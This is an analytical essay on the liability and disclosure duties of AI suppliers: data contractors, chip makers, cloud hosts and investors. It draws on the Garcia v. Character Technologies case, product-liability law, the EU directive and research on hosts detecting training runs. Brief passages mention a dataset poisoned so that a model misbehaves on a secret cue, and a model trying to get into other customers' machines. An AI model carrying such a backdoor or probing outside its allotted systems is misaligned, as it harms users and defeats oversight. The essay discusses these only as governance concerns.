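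For a frontier model, the first route would cover a dataset that somebody had poisoned to make the model misbehave on a secret cue. Well-made exercises in breaking into software aren't defective, so the contractor who wrote them would be liable only through the second route. The contractor would probably be liable if its staff helped decide which abilities the model should acquire, but probably not if the training firm simply ordered 10,000 exercises of a certain kind. The law is therefore more lenient than the moral test for specific inputs, because a supplier can make something for one dangerous product without helping to design that product.

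### Leaving the warning to the buyer

Some materials, such as solvents, are dangerous to handle even when they aren't defective, and their sellers ordinarily have to warn users. Two related defenses let a seller leave the warning to its customer. The bulk-supplier defense covers companies that deliver by the tank car to a manufacturer that repackages the material. These suppliers can't label the bottles the manufacturer fills, so instead of warning users directly they may warn the manufacturer, or make sure that it already knows the danger and can pass the warning on. The sophisticated-intermediary defense extends the same reasoning to other knowledgeable buyers.

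The California Supreme Court set out the second defense in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). The seller must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is or should be aware of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people downstream. Special Electric had brokered asbestos to Johns-Manville, one of the most experienced asbestos companies in the world, but the defense failed because the evidence did not establish that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

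A training firm is about as sophisticated a buyer as a chip maker could find. A cloud host that reads the firm's published test results for each new model can reasonably rely on the firm to give any warnings. If the host discovers that the firm has been hiding bad results, it can no longer reasonably do so, and it loses its defense when the public most needs a warning from someone else.

### When a product needs someone else's dangerous part

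Sometimes the danger comes from a part that the buyer adds later. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned five companies that made pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work as intended, but the companies delivered much of it without any, and the Navy added it later. Two sailors, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune, so the families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn the men, who could then have worn masks.

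Lower courts disagreed about such cases. Some held a manufacturer liable whenever it could foresee that someone would combine its product with a dangerous part. Others excused it unless it had made, sold or installed the part itself. The Supreme Court chose a rule in between, by six votes to three. A manufacturer has a duty to warn when its product requires an added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger. A product counts as requiring a part if, for example, it would be useless without one, or the manufacturer tells buyers to add it.

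A chip doesn't meet the first condition, since it works without a dangerous model. A training firm might meet it by selling a model that is useful only with another company's software for operating computers. If the firm also has reason to know that the two together can break into networks, then by the reasoning in *DeVries* it should warn about the combination. The Court thought the maker of the main product would often be better placed to warn than a parts maker, which may know only that its part could be used in many different products. But it did not rule out that a parts maker might sometimes have to warn as well.

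Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, would have required each manufacturer to warn only about its own product. He wrote that a cook who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives, not about undercooked meat. He thought that spreading the duty to warn among several companies would weaken the incentive of the company best able to warn, and overwhelm users with fine print. He also asked whether a company may assume that the maker of the dangerous part will give its own warning. The majority did not answer that question, although the same assumption could keep every company in the bank example from giving a warning.

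*DeVries* binds courts only in maritime cases, where the law has traditionally been protective of sailors. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that in other cases, under the commentary to section 5, suppliers still generally have to warn only about the risks of their own products.

### Why Congress protected the makers of implant materials

Even a supplier that wins in court may decide the business isn't worth the legal costs. In the 1980s a Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants using Teflon from DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and then stopped selling material for permanent implants, as did other suppliers.

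Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 because it worried that patients would soon be unable to get pacemakers and heart valves. Under the Act, a company that supplies raw materials or parts for an implant is liable to a patient only if it also made the implant, sold it, or delivered materials that did not meet the agreed specifications. It can have other claims dismissed before the expensive exchange of evidence. After a judgment against the manufacturer, a court can in some circumstances bring the supplier back into the case if the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the injury.

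Chip makers could ask for similar protection, but their argument would be weaker. Implant materials were a trivial part of DuPont's sales, so a few lawsuits were enough to make it stop supplying them. AI, by contrast, is a huge business for Nvidia. Implant makers also had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that their devices were safe, so Congress could excuse the suppliers without leaving the implants unchecked. American law requires no equivalent approval for a frontier model.

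### The claims against Google in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied section 5 to a company that had supplied an AI firm. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with chatbots on the app Character.AI. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with one of its characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

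The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the May 2025 ruling shows what would be enough to make Google liable, not what Google did.

Shazeer and De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two men left that November to form Character Technologies, and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal under which it received a license to the company's model, rehired both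 founders and gave up its note.

Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. It denied that the app contained any proprietary Google part and denied substantially participating in integrating one. It also denied knowing of any wrongdoing by Character Technologies and argued that being an investor and service provider did not make it an accomplice.

The court did agree with Google that it had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology like LaMDA's that Google had made public. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers copied a brand-name company's label. The brand-name company had not supplied them with a component merely by writing a label they chose to copy.

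But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, that the model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing. The judge held that this considerable involvement, if real, could amount to substantial participation. She contrasted it with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker Saturn. That collaboration alone did not make the seat company a participant in the car's design, since most parts are meant to fit into a larger product.

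The alleged contribution of technology is the stronger part of this reasoning. Computing is a but-for cause of an app that can't run without it, but so is electricity, and a power company doesn't help design a chatbot by supplying it with power. The judge also treated the supply of chips as evidence that Google had helped integrate its models, although a company can rent out chips without knowing anything about the model its customer runs on them.

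Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on the ruling, fears that anyone who offers a language model for others to build on could now be strictly liable for whatever those others build. He expects model makers would then stop letting other companies customize their models. The ruling doesn't go quite that far, because the supplier of a sound model is strictly liable only if it participates substantially in the integration and the integration makes the product defective. The alleged defect in *Garcia* was that the characters acted too much like people, with many insisting they were real. A firm that supplied a plain model and had no say in those characters would have a good defense.

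The component-parts rule applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. The court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. It also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

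### Knowing help and ordinary service

Garcia's other main claim against Google was that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires a wrong by someone else, knowledge of that wrong, and substantial assistance in committing it. The knowledge must be actual, so a bank that ignores suspicious activity in a customer's account does not aid the customer's fraud, even if a more careful bank would have investigated.

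Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA and that Character.AI was built on LaMDA. The judge found that, if this was true, one could plausibly infer that Google knew its customer was distributing a defective product. On Garcia's account, Google knew this from its earlier role as LaMDA's developer. Goldman points out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done about the problem since 2021. Evidence that they had fixed it, or thought they had, might have defeated the claim later.

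On assistance, the judge had to distinguish the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS), one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms, and had recommended its material to interested users. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong, and that the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user. Their main failing was not doing enough to remove it, and the family identified no duty that would have required them to cut off such customers.

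The Court weighed assistance and knowledge together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. It did not think a phone company would normally be aiding and abetting drug deals arranged by phone, according to an excerpt in the Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh*. Even the allegation that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed, because the plaintiffs did not specify how much money was involved.

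The Florida judge said Google's services to Character Technologies differed from Twitter's because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character's needs. The second reason is better, since steel mills also sell only to sophisticated customers and nobody thinks this makes them accomplices. If tailoring is what matters, a host that rents the same machines on the same terms to film studios and training firms is close to Twitter's position, while a host that designs a data center around one company's next model is closer to Google's.

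In her ruling, the judge mentioned Google's investment, a convertible note, but relied on the computing, the technology and Google's knowledge. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by an organization that represented the family, describes the decision as opening a path for claims against companies that provide money and infrastructure for harmful products. The judge's reasons support that description for infrastructure, but the ruling gives little help to someone suing a company that only put in money.

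### What the court left open, and how the case ended

The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them because they did not live there. Garcia accepted that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply, but argued that the company was merely their alter ego, which would let the court treat its contacts with Florida as theirs. To prove this, she would have had to show that they controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. She alleged that they had personally written much of the model's code, had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and had left behind a shell when they returned to Google.

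The judge thought these allegations could conceivably support the theory. She allowed Garcia to gather evidence about jurisdiction and denied the founders' motions, but said the founders could file them again in 90 days. She therefore did not decide whether writing the code would by itself have made them liable.

She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care under Florida's version of the risk-creation rule. In Florida, people who create a general and foreseeable risk of harming others must reduce it or see that others take precautions, if they are in a position to control it. She wrote that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public. That is clearly true of Character Technologies, but it is harder to apply to Google, which had refused to release the earlier model and, at least by its own account, did not distribute Character.AI. She treats the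 defendants as a group here and does not explain how Google was in a position to control the app.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. According to the newspaper Dawn, the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the companies did not disclose the terms. In October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI was bankrupt. By then, no court had decided whether Google was a component maker or an accomplice.

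### The new European rules

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The old rules continue to cover earlier products.

Under the directive, software is a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name, so a firm that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A company that stripped the safeguards from a model and sold the result might well qualify.

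The directive defines a component as any physical or intangible item, raw material or related service that forms part of a product or connects to it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, so a cloud service that runs a finished model might count. The component's maker is liable if the component is defective, makes the whole product defective, and was added with the product manufacturer's consent. The maker has a defense if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions.

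This corresponds to the first route in section 5. There is no separate route for a supplier of non-defective parts that helped with the design, although such a company might count as one of the product's developers.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Supplying software at no charge can still be a commercial activity if the supplier receives personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

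Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. The bank in the earlier example could not use it to recover its losses from a break-in, but a customer might be able to claim if the attackers destroyed their family photographs.

### Dividing the bill

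Companies that are liable for the same harm under the directive are jointly and severally liable, which means a victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a break-in costs its victims $10 million, and a court finds the training firm 70% responsible, the cloud host 20% and a data contractor 10%. If the training firm is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the victims get $3 million. If each company is liable for the whole, the victims can get $10 million, but the host may have to pay all of it, which is five times its share.

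*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a way to work out each person's share of responsibility. It divides the life of an AI system into five layers: the choice of what the system will optimize for, training, deployment, use, and supervision after release. At each layer, a court would ask what someone intentionally decided, whether the decision foreseeably contributed to the harm, and what share that person should bear. The more specifically the person's intention shaped the harmful output, the larger the share. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chooses the odds but not any particular roll.

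This fits the training firm, whose choices affect the odds most. It also explains why a user who deliberately defeats good safeguards should bear more of the blame. Hilbert's first layer is less convincing, because it groups investors with developers as the people who decide what the system optimizes for. Investors without votes, such as Anthropic's, don't normally make that decision.

Hilbert admits that proving each company's share is difficult when different companies provide the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it, and he cites *Garcia* as an example. He suggests several existing schemes as models, including Superfund, the American program for cleaning up toxic sites. As he describes it, each polluter pays its share and must prove any claim that it owes less. In practice the law is harsher, because a polluter can owe the entire cost unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing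 it.

In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railroads showed a reasonable basis for dividing the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. They had owned 19% of the site and leased it to a chemical business for 45% of the time the business operated there. The chemicals that spilled on their part accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, raised that by half to allow for error, and charged the railroads 9% of the cost. The Supreme Court accepted this. It also cleared Shell, which had sold chemicals to the business knowing that some would spill during delivery, because Shell had not intended to dispose of them there.

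The calculation was possible because the area of land and the length of a lease can be measured. For a frontier model, a court could count the chips or the hours of computing, but these inputs multiply one another's effects, so nobody could say how much of a break-in any particular chip caused.

Another of Hilbert's models compensates people without deciding who was responsible. The United States taxes each dose of vaccine and uses the money to compensate people for injuries. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. He also mentions the shared insurance fund that all nuclear operators pay into. A levy on large training runs could work similarly. It would pay victims sooner, but contributors would have little reason to find out what went wrong if the fund paid without an investigation, so Hilbert would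 keep liability for fault alongside it.

### Paying afterwards and warning beforehand

All these rules require an injury. Until someone breaks into the bank, it has no loss to claim, even if the cloud host knows the model can break in. The creator-level disclosure duty arises from the hazard itself, so a contributor could breach or comply with it without anyone being hurt.

A claim for failure to warn comes closest to closing the gap. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son away from the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge let that claim go ahead. If such claims succeed often enough, companies will warn users to avoid being sued. But the usual remedy is damages after a company has failed to warn, and a supplier that escapes liability under section 5 has no such incentive to warn, even if it knows the crucial fact.

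Liability also depends on who can pay, but responsibility for disclosure shouldn't. Plaintiffs sued the pump makers and DuPont partly because companies closer to the danger were bankrupt. That may be a reason to make a solvent supplier pay, but bankruptcy has no bearing on which company could have warned people in time.

The rule on aiding and abetting might discourage companies from learning about hazards. Google's studies of LaMDA became evidence that it knew of the danger, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that a cloud host should avoid studying its customers' models. A duty to disclose would counter that incentive if it covered dangers the company should have realized existed. Lawmakers could also protect suppliers from most damages, as Congress did for the makers of implant materials, on condition that they promptly report any serious danger they discover.

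## Chip makers and cloud providers

Protecting suppliers who report dangers would achieve little if they never learned of any. Chip makers and cloud providers differ greatly in how much they can learn about dangers and in how hard they are to replace.

### From lithography to the data center

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC uses them to manufacture chips that other companies design. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC had 72.5% of the contract manufacturing market in the second quarter of 2026, and second-place Samsung had 5.9%. That market includes chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI.

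Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put Nvidia's share of the market for specialized AI chips at over 90%. They attribute this partly to CUDA, the software that comes with Nvidia's chips, because customers find it costly to switch. But some of Nvidia's biggest customers also design chips for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned more AI computing power than any other company, thanks to its own chips, called TPUs.

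Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These figures include ordinary business computing. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

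In their map of the supply chain, Cen and colleagues found 740 companies with ties in AI chips and computing. Those ties were as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally. For data, which had 559 companies, the equivalent number was about 38. This method counts ties rather than money, so it probably understates how much the largest companies dominate.

The companies that are hardest to replace tend to be the furthest removed from training the model. A training firm that stopped working with Oracle could rent computing power from Microsoft, but chip factories have no other supplier for the machines ASML makes. ASML sells only to those factories and may never learn which models its machines helped to produce, whereas Oracle knows which firm is renting its computers. If being indispensable made a company a creator, the heaviest duty would fall on a company with almost nothing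 to disclose. It would also be hard to exclude Zeiss, the German company that is the only maker of the mirrors ASML's machines need.

### Four ways to supply computing

In the simplest arrangement, a chip maker sells a standard product on the open market. For example, Oracle agreed to buy 30,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, according to a March 2025 press report collected by Cen and colleagues. Oracle rents computing to many customers, so AMD could not tell from the order whose models the chips would train.

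A chip maker can also design a chip jointly with one training firm. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy custom AI chips that would together draw 10 gigawatts of power. OpenAI was to design the chips, using what it had learned from building models, and Broadcom was to help develop and deploy them. The chips are therefore a specific input, but substantial participation requires the supplier to help design the finished product, and here the training firm is shaping the supplier's chip. Broadcom would come closer to substantial participation if its engineers helped decide what OpenAI's next model should be able to do.

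An input can also stop being specific. Google designed its TPUs for its own use, but they are now becoming a product that its competitors can buy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs until it began to supply them to other companies, such as Anthropic, in 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX owns xAI, which trains the rival model Grok, so it is another host that already knows a good deal about what such models can do.

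This kind of computing is a general input, but the orders can be enormous. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A cloud provider may offer the same machines to everyone and still give a customer of that size a lot of individual attention.

Finally, a host can build a cluster, a large group of connected computers, for one customer. Amazon's Project Rainier supplies data centers to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal in computing power to 470,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the main one.

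None of these arrangements gives the supplier design control over the model. They differ on the other three questions.

| Arrangement | Is it made for one training firm? | What the supplier can learn | Could the firm replace the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip on the open market (AMD and Oracle) | No | Who bought the chips and how many | Yes, but changing software is costly |
| Jointly designed chip (Broadcom and OpenAI) | Yes | What kinds of calculation the firm wants to speed up | Only with a long delay |
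| Rented general capacity (Microsoft and OpenAI) | No | Who is using the machines, how much and in what pattern | Easily for a small job, with difficulty for the largest |
| Dedicated cluster (Amazon and Anthropic) | Yes | The same, and how much computing the firm expects to need | Only with a long delay |

Like the imaginary data center built around one firm's next model, Project Rainier is specific to its customer but not to any dangerous ability.

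### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers already record about their customers. A provider knows who pays, which chips the customer ordered and how many hours the customer used them. It also monitors power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running. Some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are.

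A host can probably tell from these records whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchange data among them in regular patterns, and have little contact with the outside internet. Cloud companies they interviewed said they often already collected such information to improve their services.

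The host can also estimate how much computing a customer has used from its billing records and a guess about efficiency. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100 chips. Each can do at most about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, so together they can do about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. At 40% of that speed, they will reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that US rules once used for reporting, in about 15 days. But the host can't tell from the total whether the customer trained one huge model or a hundred smaller ones, so it would also need to look at the pattern of use.

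More recent research has tried to identify training from electricity use alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of its power draw. The samples came from seventeen language models and twenty-five tasks unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished between training a model, running one and other work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

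A power meter for a whole building is much cruder than a probe on one chip, but it can still detect the rhythm of AI training. During training, the chips calculate and then exchange results, which takes less power, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

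Nobody has yet shown that the method works on measurements from a real data center, and it would also flag other tasks with a similar cycle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp's result suggests that this claim is too pessimistic for a single chip, but it may well be true of a whole building. A host has an easier task than an outside inspector because it also has the customer's name and billing records.

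Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a host has to report what it finds, since it could report a customer that had done nothing reportable. They suggested that hosts ask customers what they are doing, compare the answers with the records and investigate doubtful cases.

Most of what a host can't see is information the public needs. A host can't normally inspect a customer's code or training data, or check whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware, might one day let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets. For now, a host would probably have to rely on the customer's system card, as the public does, to learn whether a model could break into a bank's computer systems.

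A host still has some evidence that outsiders lack. If a training firm said it had stopped training for safety reasons, the host could see whether a large run was still under way. It might also notice a model trying to get into other customers' machines. A host that resells the finished model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude, can test it once it has access.

However, each host sees only its own machines, so a firm that rents from four companies may seem to each of them to be running a smaller project than it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for hosts to add up the hours each customer uses and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Hosts could do this without looking at any code, but somebody would have to combine their totals.

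### What these companies tell investors

Chip makers know less than hosts about how customers use their products, but they can identify their largest customers and some of those customers' own customers. Between 2024 and 2026, four or five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. In its annual report for the year ending in January 2026, Nvidia also told investors that "one AI research and deployment company contributed to a meaningful amount of our revenue" by renting from cloud providers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI.

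If Nvidia can trace its revenue through a cloud provider to one training firm, it can't plausibly claim not to know who uses its chips. But Nvidia can know who the firm is and how much it spends without knowing what the firm's models can do.

Companies also warn investors about misuse. In its annual report for the year ending in January 2025, Nvidia said that AI products with unintended consequences, or with controversial effects on matters such as human rights and privacy, could damage its reputation or expose it to legal liability. In its fiscal 2024 report, Microsoft gave a similar warning that also covered customers using or adapting its AI in unintended ways.

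These warnings are about the companies' own losses. A bank would learn from them only that someone might misuse AI, which it already knows. The warnings make it hard for either company to claim later that misuse was unforeseeable, but a general worry about misuse falls well short of the actual knowledge that aiding and abetting requires.

### Microsoft and the safety board

Microsoft has probably come closer than any other host to controlling the design of a customer's models. It set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. A host with a seat on such a board learns far more about the models than its billing records could show. It also shares in deciding whether the public will face the hazard, but only if the board can block a release rather than just comment on it.

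The board may have had little power in practice. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's allegation that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft, which hosted GPT-4 but did not train it, at first denied that the tests had used the model. It then confirmed that some had used an early version, and said that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

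It is unclear whether the board still operates. The partnership has loosened, and press reports from April 2026 in Cen and colleagues' collection describe it as no longer exclusive. After the two companies renegotiated their agreement that month, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. If the board has lapsed, Microsoft has lost its say over new releases but keeps whatever it learned about the models the board reviewed.

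### Proposals to make providers report

American officials and lawmakers have tried several times to require reports from cloud providers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required AI developers to tell the government about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to obtain information from the companies that owned or rented out the machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the order remained in effect until January 2025.

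In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers, similar to the rules for banks. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI that was the basis for the reports on AI training.

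This proposal would have required a cloud provider to report that a customer was training a large model, but not to test the model or warn anyone it might endanger. The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would also have missed most of the firms discussed here, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels.

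The department's second proposal, in September 2024, would have required companies to report every quarter if they owned, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster with fast internal connections that could do more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed. The proposal also covered firms training models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which the department would have asked about safety tests and security. The department had not finalized this rule either when Trump rescinded the order.

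The cluster rule would have required a cluster's owner to report on its own equipment. A government could use such reports to learn where someone might train a frontier model, but not whether anyone had trained a dangerous one. A cloud provider with no models of its own would have had no safety tests to describe.

California's SB 1047 would have required more of cloud providers. Before letting a customer use enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a computing cluster would have had to establish who the customer was and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records that the state's attorney general could request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people would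 use them. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed the following year, left out the duties for cluster operators.

SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to be able to cut off customers as well as keep records on them. But it left the company that trained a model responsible for testing it and writing a safety plan. None of these proposals would have required a cloud provider to find out what a model could do and tell the public, which is a creator's main duty.

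Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which must keep records, check identities and act against illicit flows of money. Banks have these duties even though they aren't regarded as the creators of their customers' crimes. Lawmakers can likewise give a supplier demanding duties without first deciding that it created the danger.

### Creators or witnesses

There are three main arguments for treating chip makers and cloud providers as creators of frontier AI's hazards. Frontier models need their products, some of these companies tailor their products to a single firm, and they make a great deal of money from the result.

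The measures of causation support the first argument, but they support it equally for every other indispensable contributor. Still, if a supplier is indispensable, that is a good reason to expect it to use its bargaining power. TSMC could ask Nvidia what it knows about dangerous uses of its chips, and Nvidia could ask its largest customers the same question. Neither company needs to have designed a model to do this.

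A better argument for counting a supplier as a creator is that it tailored its product to the customer. The judge in *Garcia* relied partly on this argument when she let the claim about Google's cloud services go ahead. The argument is strongest when the supplier adapts its product to the dangerous ability. Even a chip made for a single customer usually doesn't meet that standard, because doing a certain kind of arithmetic faster makes a training run cheaper whatever the model is learning. A host would meet it by building a realistic copy of a bank's network so that its customer's model could practice attacking it.

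The argument from profit depends on how the supplier earns its money. A host that charges rent gets paid even if the model turns out to be useless, while one that takes a share of sales earns more as more people use the model. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its total revenue, as their share of revenue from the Claude models they sold. It seems fair to ask companies that profit this way to help pay for any damage, perhaps through a levy. But a company can profit from AI, as an electricity company does from training runs, without having anything to disclose.

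Most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading training firms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that the leading firms together probably used less than half. This is a good defense for Nvidia, which sells to nearly everyone, but a weaker one for the makers of more specialized chips. Epoch AI's rough calculation suggests that about 58% of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips went to Anthropic, and the share may be close to 100% at Amazon's Indiana campus.

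The lack of design control is a stronger defense. A host can switch off its machines, but that can't make a model safer or recall one that the firm has already copied elsewhere. Heim and colleagues confirm that hosts can easily cut off a customer, but usually can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code. If only one host could train a certain model, and it was free to refuse, I would say that it had part of the design control, because it would decide whether the model came into existence. Anthropic had at least four hosts in 2026, so none of them was in that position.

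Chip makers and hosts are therefore enablers in all four arrangements, unless they help decide what the model will be like or whether to release it. But a host that sees as much as Amazon probably does at Project Rainier should do more than a company that sells chips to strangers. It can keep records of large training runs, ask its customer for safety test results, and go to a regulator if its observations contradict the customer's public statements. Amazon could report when a large run began and ended, and Anthropic would have to explain what the run produced.

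## Investors

Amazon rents machines to Anthropic and is also a large shareholder, so it might owe the public something as an investor too. For most investors, though, owning part of a company is a much looser tie to its models than renting it machines would be.

### Four kinds of investor

Someone whose pension is in an index fund may own Anthropic shares without knowing it. The fund buys whatever is in the index, its manager casts any votes, and she knows only what the newspapers print about the company. She has probably never given Anthropic any money, because funds mostly buy shares from other investors, who keep the payment. Even in the public offering, under the terms that Anthropic (2026) announced in November, existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of the 980 million shares, and the company would receive nothing for those.

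An early venture backer funds the company, often when few others will. It typically gets regular financial reports in return, a veto over decisions such as selling the company, and sometimes a seat on the board. A director can ask about safety tests, which an ordinary shareholder has no general right to see. Most of these special rights end when the company goes public.

A strategic investor wants something besides a return, such as a license to the technology or a big customer for its data centers. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, hosted its models and set up a joint board to review them before release. Such rights come from contracts rather than shares, so they can be stronger than the size of the stake suggests. In one class action, ChatGPT users allege that Microsoft forced OpenAI to use only its cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports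 that the judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. Even if the users are right, control over where a model runs does not amount to control over what it can do.

A founder with controlling votes usually runs the company too, and so may decide both.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the people who own most of the company do not control it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

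| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
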